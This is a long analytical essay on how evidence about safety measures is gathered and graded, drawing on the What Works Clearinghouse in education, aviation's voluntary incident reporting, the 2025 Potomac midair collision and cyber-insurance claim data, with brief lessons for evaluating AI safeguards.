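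The 2015 rules made the other 195 eligible, but their developers had little reason to apply. The registry's staff could search for those trials but could find only the ones that somebody had written up and made available. They would then give priority to the programmes with positive results.

A body that graded AI safeguards would have the same difficulty, unless it could find out about tests that companies had not submitted.

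Other programmes were missing from the registry because nobody had tested them. The National Association for Children of Alcoholics complained that many promising programmes had never had the federal support or large grants needed for an evaluation. Some of them may have been better than anything on the list and others may have been useless, but reviewers couldn't tell which without trials that somebody would have had to fund.

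## The What Works Clearinghouse in education

SAMHSA filled its health registry largely with programmes that developers chose to submit, and later struggled to correct for that. Reviewers at the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, which dates from 2002, instead pick a topic or programme, search for all the eligible research on it, and decide which studies are sound enough to count. A publisher that sells a maths course can't leave out an unfavourable study if the reviewers can find it.

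Outsiders can still suggest studies. The What Works Clearinghouse says in its FAQ that staff set priorities once a year and keep on file any submissions that don't fit a current review. They may move faster on a study that has received a lot of media attention, or one that the department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), sponsored. So developers can draw attention to a good result, but they don't control when reviewers examine it or what else the reviewers read. The What Works Clearinghouse has reviewed nearly 10,000 studies.

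### How a review works

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) sets out its rules in a handbook of more than 220 pages. Reviewers first search for studies and screen out ineligible ones, such as those that cover the wrong age group or have no comparison group.

Reviewers then check the outcome test and look for a *confounding factor*, something other than the programme that separates the two groups completely. A study fails if, for example, one teacher taught every class that used a new textbook and another taught every class that didn't, because nobody can tell the textbook's effect from the teacher's.

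Reviewers then check how students ended up in each group. A well-run randomised trial can "meet standards without reservations", the highest rating, while a quasi-experiment can at best "meet standards with reservations".

Randomised trials can lose that advantage through *attrition*, the loss of participants before the final test. For example, a trial of maths software that teaches nothing might have 100 students in each group and scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the 20 weakest students in the software group get frustrated and leave, the remaining 80 will score about 3.5 points higher on average than the comparison group, an effect size of 0.35. Reviewers therefore look at how many students left overall and how much the losses differed between the two groups.

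A trial with high attrition can still pass, but only with reservations. Like a quasi-experiment, it has to show *baseline equivalence*, meaning that the groups of students in the final analysis were similar at the start. The study passes if the groups' earlier scores differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations. If they differed by 0.05 to 0.25, the researchers must also have adjusted for the difference. The study fails if the difference was above 0.25, because reviewers don't trust an adjustment to fix a gap that large.

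Finally, reviewers combine the studies that passed and give the programme a separate rating for each type of outcome.

### From 115 studies to seven

Cognitive Tutor is a secondary school maths course that combines textbooks with software that adapts to each student. The American company Carnegie Learning developed and publishes it. What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016) identified 115 studies of the course. Reviewers ruled 93 ineligible, and 15 of the remaining 22 failed to meet the standards.

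Five of those 15 were Carnegie Learning's own research reports. Four of the five failed because reviewers couldn't attribute the results to the course alone. The reviewers also rejected the middle school part of a large randomised trial because the researchers had not shown that the two groups of students were equivalent.

Seven studies were left.

| Where the study took place | Students | Subject | Result |
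|---|---|---|---|
| Maui, Hawaii | 344 | Algebra | Negative, but small and not significant |
| Three schools in Oklahoma | 255 | Algebra | Positive and fairly large, but not significant |
| Nine high-poverty schools | 270 | Algebra | No clear effect |
| 73 high schools in seven states | 11,066 | Algebra | No clear effect |
| Pittsburgh | About 250 | Algebra | Positive and significant |
| Miami | 658 | General maths | No clear effect |
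| Baltimore County | 669 | Geometry | Negative and significant |

The reviewers rated Cognitive Tutor as having "mixed effects" on algebra, "no discernible effects" on general maths and "potentially negative effects" on geometry. They also listed four other courses in the series, including Algebra II, for which they had no acceptable evidence.

To make the size of these effects easier to understand, the clearinghouse converts them into an *improvement index*, the number of percentile places an average student would be expected to move after taking the course. The index was +4 for algebra, so a student at the 50th percentile would rise to the 54th. In geometry, the same student would fall to the 42nd.

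The null results also lowered Cognitive Tutor's rating. The What Works Clearinghouse (2007) had earlier rated its effects on middle school maths as "potentially positive". The two reviews covered different age groups, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it is a good sign that a rating can fall as evidence comes in. In the 73 high schools, students in the second year of the trial did significantly better with Cognitive Tutor, but the difference was no longer significant after the reviewers adjusted for the number of comparisons the researchers had made. The improvement may have been real, perhaps because teachers needed a year of practice, or it may have been luck.

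Carnegie Learning had published its own reports on the two favourable algebra studies, from Oklahoma and Pittsburgh. Together they included about 4 per cent of the algebra students, while the trial in 73 high schools included 91 per cent, yet each study counted once towards the rating. Anyone who relied on the largest trial would have concluded that the course had no clear effect on algebra, which is less favourable than the "mixed" rating.

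Verdicts on individual studies have been less stable than one would expect from such detailed rules. The Oklahoma study, the most favourable of the algebra studies with an effect of 19 percentile places, met the standards without reservations in June 2016. That September, according to What Works Clearinghouse's *What evidence matters?* (2016), it failed a review for a grant competition because the researchers had not shown that the groups were equivalent.

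Something similar happened to the large trial. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) lists a failure in December 2025 and a pass without reservations in May 2026, though the entries mix the trial's middle school and high school parts. Reviewers apply different versions of the rules at different times, which may explain some of these reversals. A school that read only the latest rating wouldn't know how close the decision had been.

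### The developer effect

The Cognitive Tutor studies fit a wider pattern. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) uses the clearinghouse's data to compare studies of the same programme. Studies that developers had conducted or paid for found effects that were, on average, 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies. The researchers adjusted for other features of the studies and programmes that might explain the gap.

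A gap of this size can easily lead a school to the wrong choice. Suppose independent researchers find an effect of 0.15 for one reading course and would find 0.10 for a second. If the only study of the second course comes from its developer, the expected result is 0.17, and the school will probably choose the second course even though it is less effective.

Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that pays for a study usually expects a report whatever the result, while a company can choose not to release one, or leave out the outcomes that didn't improve. But the researchers say the reasons for the gap aren't clear. Developers may also give schools more help with the programme than ordinary customers get. In that case the larger effects would be real, but a school that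 bought the programme without the extra help shouldn't expect them.

Even a thorough search misses studies that companies never released. Reviewers can't correct for this by dividing every developer's result by 1.7, because some developers publish everything. The researchers recommend preregistration.

Developers can also influence the results through the choice of test. In a later article, Betsy Wolf, then at the Department of Education, and a co-author used the clearinghouse's data to compare outcome measures from people with a potential stake in the programme, such as its developers or the researchers studying it, with independent measures, such as national assessments. Average effects were smaller on the independent measures, and differences in study quality, the students or how well schools had carried out the programmes did not seem to explain the gap.

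The two kinds of test apparently measure rather different things. If a vocabulary course teaches 200 words and its developer tests students on those words, students who took the course will do well, but their general reading may be no better. The developer's test can show whether students learned what the course taught. Wolf questions whether schools should choose programmes on that basis when they are responsible for results on independent tests.

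AI companies often write their own tests too. A filter will probably stop more of the test attacks its builders wrote than of the attacks strangers come up with.

### Large trials with small effects

Funders could try to avoid these problems by paying independent researchers to run large randomised trials and publishing every result. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England and a centre within IES in the United States have done this on a large scale. Both require independent evaluators, preregistration and publication whatever the outcome.

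*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 large randomised trials involving more than 1.2 million students. The average effect size was 0.06, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. In a well-known synthesis of more than 800 earlier reviews, the typical effect was 0.40. Unpublished failures probably explain some of the difference, but the 141 trials also relied more on independent tests and compared programmes with ordinary teaching, both of which tend to produce smaller effects.

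The results were also imprecise. The average 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.30 wide, so a trial that found an effect of 0.06 would typically have had an interval from −0.09 to 0.21. That ranges from a loss of 4 percentile places to a gain of 8. A school couldn't tell from such a result whether to adopt the programme or avoid it.

To count how often this happened, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a *Bayes factor* for each trial, which is how probable the data would be if the programme worked, divided by how probable they would be if it had no effect. They treated anything between one third and 3 as uninformative. By this standard, 40 per cent of the trials were uninformative, 38 per cent supported the conclusion that the programme had no effect, and 23 per cent that it worked. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The exact shares depend on how large an effect one expects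 from a programme that works, which Lortie-Forgues and Inglis assumed would usually be below 0.2.

One answer is to run bigger trials. For an interval centred on 0.06 to exclude zero, a typical trial would need to make it less than half as wide, which takes about six times as many schools and students. The EEF already spends around £500,000 on a trial. In *Informing Better Trial Design*, Sims (2020) accepts the figure of 40 per cent but argues that larger trials are feasible and affordable, and that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis dismissed them because of a miscalculation. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2020) reply in *On the practicality of extremely large educational RCTs* that they doubt such trials are practical. England may not have enough schools to make every trial six times larger. The EEF's evaluations had already involved more than half of them, according to Nevill in *How do we make EEF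 trials as informative as possible?*

AI companies could run trials on millions of accounts at little cost, which helps with common problems but much less with rare ones. If a filter cuts serious misuse from 12 incidents per million accounts to 6, a trial with a million accounts in each group would probably miss the improvement because the counts vary so much by chance.

The 141 trials were still worth running. More than half gave a usable answer, and schools can save a lot of money by learning that a popular programme does nothing. Tyler and Drew recount education researchers' joke about the "Nothing Works Clearinghouse" in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs*, but their more serious complaint is about the imprecise results, which can't be used to rank programmes or even to rule one out.

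### Too strict and too lenient

Some critics think the clearinghouse excludes too much evidence. *Does the What Works Clearinghouse Work?* reports that it gave positive ratings to Reading Recovery, which scholars had found ineffective, but not to Direct Instruction, which was highly effective according to the wider research. NIFDI's *Recently published paper explores problems with What Works Clearinghouse* similarly complains that the ratings draw on only a small portion of the available evidence. NIFDI promotes Direct Instruction, so it has an interest in how the programme is rated.

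The clearinghouse uses only a small share of the studies, as the seven out of 115 show. Excluding the rest makes sense if most of them overstate effects, because adding them would make the answer less accurate. But a strict cut-off also wastes information. A study whose groups differed by 0.26 standard deviations at the start is hardly worse than one whose groups differed by 0.24, but only the second can count.

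Other critics think the ratings are too generous. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that examines claims about social programmes, objected to the clearinghouse's rating of "potentially positive effects" for CRISS, an education programme. The reviewers had found two acceptable studies and averaged their results as if the studies were equally good. Straight Talk on Evidence considered one of them, a large randomised trial sponsored by IES, far more credible than the other.

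The clearinghouse also used to credit effects of at least 0.25 as "substantively important" even when they weren't statistically significant, as it did for the Oklahoma algebra study. According to HuffPost's *“Substantively Important” Isn’t Substantive. It Also Isn’t Important*, 46 per cent of the reading and maths outcomes with positive or potentially positive ratings were not significant. Small studies are the most likely to produce large effects by luck, so this rule favoured the results that most needed checking.

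These criticisms are less contradictory than they seem. If reviewers exclude every study that misses a threshold and count the rest equally, they will be too harsh on some weak studies and too lenient on others. The 2022 handbook's averaging method gives more weight to more precise results, which should prevent a repeat of the CRISS rating but wouldn't correct for bias in a precise study.

Clearinghouses also disagree with each other. Education Week's *What makes an education intervention evidence-based?* (2024) describes a comparison of 10 of them, covering nearly 1,360 education programmes. Of these programmes, 83 per cent had a rating from only one clearinghouse. When more than one clearinghouse had rated a programme, the ratings were consistent less than a third of the time, although reviewers agreed more often about what didn't work. A developer whose programme has several ratings can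 advertise the best one.

### Slow reviews and few readers

In February 2026 IES published *Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences*, a review of its work led by Amber Northern, an adviser to the Department of Education. It found that the clearinghouse's audience had shrunk over the years. The most comprehensive products could take up to three years to complete, and teachers found the website hard to navigate. Many people now look for evidence with AI systems or search engines.

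Northern also pointed out that researchers have little incentive to repeat each other's studies, because they usually want to study something new. Few programmes therefore have enough good studies to earn the highest ratings.

It's unclear how many teachers use the clearinghouse. Frederick Hess, who has trained teachers and school leaders since the 1990s, wrote in *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”* that he had never met an educator who had used it. This is an anecdote from a sceptic, but one of the people Northern consulted, a leader in education technology, also said that the clearinghouse "never really informed my work". Officials who award grants also use its reviews, so it could affect schools whose teachers never visit the website.

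The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, spent a year studying the clearinghouse with its staff. The group's *Getting ‘What Works’ in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students* proposed "living" reviews, which reviewers would update as new studies appeared. Living reviews would suit AI even better than education, because by the end of a three-year review of an AI safeguard, the company would probably have replaced the model researchers tested it on.

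### Cuts, new reviews and an undecided future

On 10 February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, announced that it had cancelled 89 Department of Education contracts worth $881 million. *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (Sparks and Klein, 2025) reports that these included the clearinghouse's. One cancelled contract, for $23.3 million, was less than a month old. Its purpose was to help outside researchers evaluate projects that the department had funded, according to *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)* (Institute of Education Sciences, 2025).

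Mark Schneider, a former director of IES, told Sparks and Klein that "all this breakage is in some ways essential", since he had spent years trying to modernise the institute's contracts and surveys. Adam Gamoran, a former chair of its advisory board, said the department should have examined which contracts were producing good results. The department doesn't seem to have done this very carefully. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on 1 December 2026, counts 108 terminated contracts and reports that the department did not consult the institute's acting director beforehand. About 90 per cent of the institute's staff had left by January 2026.

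In June 2025, after researchers sued, the department told a court that it would restore part of the clearinghouse. According to a list in Youth Today's *Education department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025), that part includes the website and reviewer training, "but no reviewing of education research". Governing's *Under Court Pressure, Feds Restore Some Education Research Initiatives* reported that the department had no plans to restore the contracts for new content.

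Reviewing resumed anyway, and in February 2026 the Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) announced 271 new study reviews since October and changes to make the process more efficient. Reviewers can evidently check individual studies fairly quickly, but combining them into a full report on a programme or topic seems to take much longer.

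Later that month Northern recommended that the clearinghouse stop its ad hoc reviews of individual studies and programmes and focus on *practice guides*. These are booklets of advice for teachers on a subject such as writing or algebra, with a rating of the evidence for each recommendation. The people she consulted said repeatedly that the guides were the clearinghouse's most useful product. Under her plan, IES would use AI to summarise the findings on a topic once enough had accumulated, and reviewers would then apply the clearinghouse's standards to the studies that merited it.

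This would probably help more teachers, because advice about teaching fractions is easier to act on than a rating of "mixed effects". But a school choosing between two products needs information about those products, and a guide to teaching geometry might not mention that Baltimore students learned less with Cognitive Tutor. Users of SAMHSA's registry lost the same kind of information when it closed.

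The government has not announced whether it will follow the recommendation. Linda McMahon, the Secretary of Education, did not commit to it when the report came out (Sawchuk and Stone, 2026, *Will the Ed. Dept. Act on Recommendations to Overhaul Its Research Arm?*). In August IES adopted several of Northern's proposals for research grants, such as concentrating on reading and on science and maths, but none of the changes listed in AERA's *IES Resumes Research Grant Competitions for FY 2027* (2026) concerns the clearinghouse.

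Congress rejected a proposal to cut IES's budget by 67 per cent, as FABBS's *FY26 Offers Hope for IES and the Science of Reading Hearing* reports, but money is not the only obstacle. GAO found that IES still had no strategic vision and no plan for the staff it would need. The clearinghouse's home page, *Find What Works*, still offers practice guides, programme reports and reviews of individual studies.

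## Voluntary safety reporting in aviation

Airline crashes are too rare for anyone to test a safety measure by counting them, so aviation relies partly on reports of close calls. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe their own mistakes, and other people fix the hazards that contributed to those mistakes.

In December 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, after the pilots and a controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the information with other airlines.

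### Why pilots report to NASA

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme that received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one receiving reports. The union's concern is understandable because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences.

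In April 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Anyone involved in aviation can send one, including cabin crew and dispatchers.

Reporting also gives people limited protection from penalties, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA will not fine or suspend someone for breaking a rule if they did so by accident, reported it to NASA within 10 days, and had no violation on record from the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can still find that the person broke the rule.

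NASA received about 400 reports a month at first, and 8,841 a month in 2023. The contrast with the FAA's own programme suggests that pilots care a lot about who reads their reports and whether they could be penalised. It isn't possible to tell which mattered more, because the FAA strengthened the protection from penalties at around the same time as it handed report collection to NASA.

Protection from punishment seems to matter. Airlines run a separate scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which committees of airline, union and FAA representatives review employees' reports. American and Delta once withdrew over concerns that pilots would be punished even if they came forward, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*.

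### From a report to a repair

Two NASA analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they remove the identifying details and alert an organisation that can do something about it. They select some reports for fuller analysis and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of reporting. It destroys the original report and adds an anonymous version to a public database.

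In 2023 NASA alerted Los Angeles airport to a problem with its taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards but pilots might struggle to identify the markings in bad weather. It promised to repaint and enlarge the "X" on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway. NASA had no power to order these changes. By the end of 2023 NASA had received more than 2 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

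The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives a better example, from the airlines' scheme. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of a runway at an airport with no control tower. The crew reported it and talked freely to investigators. The pilots had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. Without their account, another crew could easily have made the same mistake.

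One honest report of this landing was enough to show that the hazard existed, and the remedy was obvious, so no comparison group was needed. Voluntary reporting works best for problems like this one, which someone can confirm by looking and then fix.

The reports are much less useful for learning how often something happens. NASA received about 22 times as many a month in 2023 as in the programme's early days, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The number depends on how much people fly, how easy it is to report and how much they fear a penalty. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace, and knows that a controller noticed, has more to gain from reporting within 10 days than someone who finds a chart confusing.

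A guide to the system, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people have often treated the database as statistically valid when it is not. It advises caution about any statistical claim based only on how many reports mention a problem.

### Adding the uneventful flights

Analysts also need data on flights where nobody reported a problem to find out how common a problem is. Many airlines routinely download data from their aircraft's recorders, whether or not anything went wrong. In 2007 the FAA began pooling these data with employees' reports and public records in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. Airlines remove names before sending their data, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines the data.

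By January 2013 the programme had data from more than 9 million flights, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Analysts can use these data to calculate the number of cockpit warnings per flight, which they can't do from voluntary reports alone because those lack the total number of flights. They can also compare airports or aircraft types. MITRE listed the "inherent bias" of voluntary reports among the problems with its data, and said it used the reports alongside other sources as indicators of possible risk.

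The pooled data also had gaps. In 2013 they included recorder data for only about 41 per cent of airline operations, and none for some types of aircraft that made more than 100,000 flights a year. One airline lacked the staff to download more than 60 to 75 per cent of its data. By 2018 the programme's participants accounted for 99 per cent of airline operations, but some sent only certain kinds of data.

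Confidentiality persuades airlines to take part, but it also limits who can learn from the results. The FAA did not let its own inspectors use the confidential data to oversee airlines. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew about the programme, 74 per cent told the auditors that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. HSToday reported that a later audit found inspectors still could not see national trends.

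### The warnings that pilots stopped trusting

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, decides what to do about many of these hazards. By 2018 its members had adopted more than 100 safety measures, which are voluntary for airlines.

One hazard it has worked on is crews flying sound aircraft into the ground, as the TWA pilots did. Modern airliners have a warning system that sounds an alarm if they get too close to terrain. In the 2000s, pilots' reports revealed that the alarm sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that crews were starting to take it less seriously. Analysts studied a cluster of these false alarms in Northern California, worked out what caused them, and used the findings to identify other places with many alarms. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team then adopted two measures to reduce them. The FAA says reported false alarms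 dropped, but gives no figure.

This is about as close as a voluntary scheme comes to the full sequence of finding a hazard, choosing a remedy and checking the result. But a drop in *reported* false alarms could also mean that pilots had got tired of reporting them. If the recorder data showed that alarms per 10,000 flights fell where airlines or controllers had made changes, and stayed the same at similar airports where they hadn't, the measures probably worked.

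The Commercial Aviation Safety Team couldn't use the crash rate to judge whether the measures worked, because the rate was already zero. By early 2009, no aircraft with a working terrain warning system had ever crashed in this way (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). The team had to rely on a proxy measure and on the reasonable assumption that pilots respond faster to an alarm they trust.

### The 83 per cent

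The FAA makes a much larger claim for the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's work as a whole, saying that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation "fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008". If voluntary cooperation caused that fall, the team's work would be one of the most successful safety programmes in history.

The FAA's article doesn't give the starting rate, the final rate or the years it averaged. According to the team's own documents, it measures fatality risk in "full planeload equivalents", so a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and a crash that kills a quarter counts as 0.25. Dividing the total by the number of flights gives the chance of dying on a flight chosen at random.

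The measure is sensible, but the numbers are tiny. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) reports a total of 13.9 planeloads from 65 accidents over 23 years, or about 0.6 a year. If crashes that killed everyone on board happened at random at that rate, more than half of all years would have none, and about one in eight would have two or more. Comparing two single years would therefore mean very little, and one crash can noticeably change even a longer average. For example, a Colgan Air flight crashed in New York State in February 2009, six weeks after the period in the claim ended. The FAA probably chose that period because it was the team's first decade, but a slightly later one would have produced a less impressive figure.

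The choice of measure matters too. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, found no consensus on how to measure the risk of flying. Newspapers had used fatal accidents per million departures or per 100,000 flight hours, while Boeing had long focused on destroyed aircraft. Boeing's measure counts a crash that destroys an empty cargo plane the same as one that kills 200 passengers.

Flying was also getting safer worldwide. MIT News's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that one passenger died for every 1.3 million boardings between 1988 and 1997, and one for every 2.7 million in the following decade, a fall in risk of about 52 per cent. It also reports that the risk has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, a trend that began long before the Commercial Aviation Safety Team existed.

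The worldwide trend gives a rough idea of how American risk might have changed without the team. If American risk had followed that trend, it would have fallen by 52%, but by the FAA's figure it fell by 83%. If both figures are right, the United States did much better than the trend. But they use different measures, the worldwide figure includes American flights, and something other than the team could have caused the extra improvement. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities".

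The timing makes it even harder to credit data sharing. The pooled data programme only began in 2007, so it can explain very little of a fall between 1998 and 2008. NASA's reporting system had been running for 22 years when the fall began. According to the auditors, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team analysed the causes of past accidents to find changes that might have prevented them, so its early evidence probably came largely from compulsory investigations. In 2013, the auditors attributed only five of the 76 measures the team had identified since 2007 to the confidential pooled data. However, the FAA says the 22 most recent measures as of 2018 all drew on the programme.

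No study seems to have isolated the effect of voluntary sharing. Such a study would be difficult now that nearly every airline takes part, but membership grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, so researchers could compare airlines that joined early with those that joined late. They would have to measure safety by cockpit warnings instead of crashes, and allow for the possibility that the most careful airlines joined first.

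### What the reports missed over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American air disaster in more than two decades, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026).

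The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA, then compared the reporting systems with records of where aircraft had flown. The figures come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) and from a presentation to the board by the head of its safety data group, Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

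| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | Any near miss | 0 |
| NASA's reporting system | Close calls between planes and helicopters | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | The same | 2.1 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | The same | 8.2 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | The same | 17.9 |
| Radar and other tracking data | Planes and helicopters within 500 feet of each other | 67 |
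| Radar and other tracking data | Planes and helicopters within 1,000 feet of each other | 787 |
| Recorders on airliners | Traffic alerts caused by helicopters | 1,332 |

The rows cover different years, and tracking data can't distinguish a near miss from a pass in which the pilot saw the other aircraft and deliberately kept clear. But the gap is still large. A search of NASA's database would have found about one close call a year, while planes and helicopters came within 500 feet of each other more than once a week.

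In March 2025, soon after the crash, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave a much larger number, 15,214 close encounters in just over three years, and said it came from a voluntary reporting system (FlightGlobal, 2025). That is 390 a month, exactly the rate Price later gave for an automated system that uses radar, so the figure probably came from radar rather than voluntary reports.

The reports were far better at describing the danger than at showing how often it occurred. Pilots wrote that controllers had not told them about nearby helicopters. Controllers described the strain of handling planes and helicopters at the same time. Other reports mentioned helicopters above their altitude limits and confusing approaches to runway 33, the one the jet was heading for. In April 2024, a pilot who had flown about 300 feet above a helicopter suggested timing the traffic so that planes and helicopters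 didn't meet. These were good hypotheses, and the tracking data could have confirmed several of them.

Reagan National looked fairly safe when measured by rates per flight, which should have corrected for uneven reporting. Airliners have a collision avoidance system that orders the pilot to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Near the airport, the system gave 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7. But it gives none to a descending plane below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. The helicopter route ran along the river at no more than 200 feet, and a helicopter on it could pass just 75 feet below a plane approaching runway 33. The count therefore left out the most dangerous encounters, even though dividing by the number of flights was right. The system does give milder traffic alerts lower down, but about half of the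 airliners using the airport didn't record them in the data their airlines collected.

The jet's operator and the unions for pilots and controllers told investigators that they had not identified a heightened risk of such a collision. According to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, Price told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed encounters one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The FAA did not adopt a working group's proposed changes to the helicopter route. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a Senate committee in 2026 that "the issue was not a lack of data". He was right that there had been plenty of warnings, but better data on low-altitude encounters would have made them harder to ignore.

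In March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts.

### What aviation had before it asked for volunteers

Voluntary reporting in aviation relies on mandatory investigations and federal rules. Homendy (2026) explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that Congress requires the NTSB to investigate all civil aviation accidents. An airline can't keep a crash out of the statistics by choosing not to report it, and federal rules define what counts as an accident. But Price found no standard definition of a close encounter between aircraft, and the NTSB's early and later counts for Washington conflicted.

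Airlines also make millions of similar flights. When two airlines fly the same type of aircraft into the same airport, a difference in their warning rates probably reflects a real difference between them. An AI company would find it much harder to tell which of its customers' conversations are comparable.

Finally, the FAA can put pressure on airlines that ignore what they learn. Since March 2018 every scheduled American airline has had to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. Adopting a particular safety measure is voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team identified, and can watch it more closely if it hasn't. If an airline refuses to follow the law, the FAA can shut it down.

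This pressure was weakest in the organisations that mattered most over Washington. The Army had no programme to monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its staff had filed no near-miss reports for the area. The FAA runs air traffic control itself, and Price found that it did not hold its controllers' organisation to the same standard as airlines for sharing hazard information with outsiders.

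The NTSB can investigate the FAA but can't give it orders. By September 2026, the NTSB had found that the FAA's responses to 11 of the NTSB's 33 recommendations were unacceptable (Shepardson). Two months later, a National Academies committee found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or to check whether its remedies worked (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

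## Security controls and cyber insurance claims

Hackers look for another way in when a company improves its defences, and people who misuse AI systems do the same. The terrain that aircraft warning systems detect doesn't adapt in this way. In both cybersecurity and AI safety, the technology changes quickly and experts recommend long lists of safeguards, called *security controls* in cybersecurity, often without knowing which ones work best.

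Insurers have a financial reason to find out which security controls work. Before they sell a policy that covers hacking, they ask the company which controls it uses. If hackers break in, the company can claim on the policy. The company's answers are self-reported, much like entries in a practice catalogue, but insurers can compare them with an outcome, which is whether the company later made a claim. Insurers also know which customers made no claim, so they can calculate claim rates.

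### From ticked boxes to claim rates

A typical questionnaire asks whether the company requires *multi-factor authentication* (MFA), which means staff need something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone. Analysts can later sort companies by their answers and compare how many in each group had an incident.

Marsh McLennan (2023), in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, matched companies' answers to its questionnaire with American claims data from November 2020 to November 2021. The data included incidents that companies had reported to their insurers but that led to no payment. For each control, Marsh McLennan calculated the share of companies that had an incident, first among those that answered "no" and then among those that answered "yes". It divided the first share by the second and called the result the control's "signal strength". If 6 per cent of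 companies that answered "no" had an incident, and 2 per cent of those that answered "yes" did, the signal strength would be 3.

| What the company said it did | Signal strength | Companies that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces standard security settings across its systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Manages administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Runs advanced security software on laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 82% |
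| Aims to fix high-severity software flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sends staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aims to fix critical software flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

Marsh McLennan is an insurance broker that also advises companies on risk, so it benefits if clients think they can use its data to decide what to buy. But in its results, enforcing standard settings, a form of "hardening", ranked well above multi-factor authentication (MFA), device security software and control of administrator rights, which most insurers had been emphasising.

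The figure for hardening is uncertain because only 4 per cent of companies said they didn't do it. In a sample of 1,000 companies, that would be 40. If 4 of those 40 had an incident and 19 of the other 960 did, the signal strength would be about 5. With two fewer incidents among the 40, it would be 2.5, and with two more it would be 7.6. The few companies that admit they don't do hardening may also be unusual in many other ways.

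### What 18 studies found

Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed academic studies and industry reports on which security controls work. They found 18 that compared security measures with what happened to real organisations under attack, 11 from industry and seven from academics. The industry studies mostly counted events such as insurance claims and ransomware attacks. The academic ones tended to count less serious problems, such as infected devices, which may never cost the company anything. Because the studies measured such different things, Woods and Seymour compared how each one ranked its controls rather than trying to calculate an average effect.

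Companies did best when they reduced their *attack surface* (the parts of their systems that an attacker can reach), for example by closing unneeded connections. Fixing software flaws quickly came second. In one insurer's data, companies using software its maker no longer supported were about 3.7 times as likely to file a claim.

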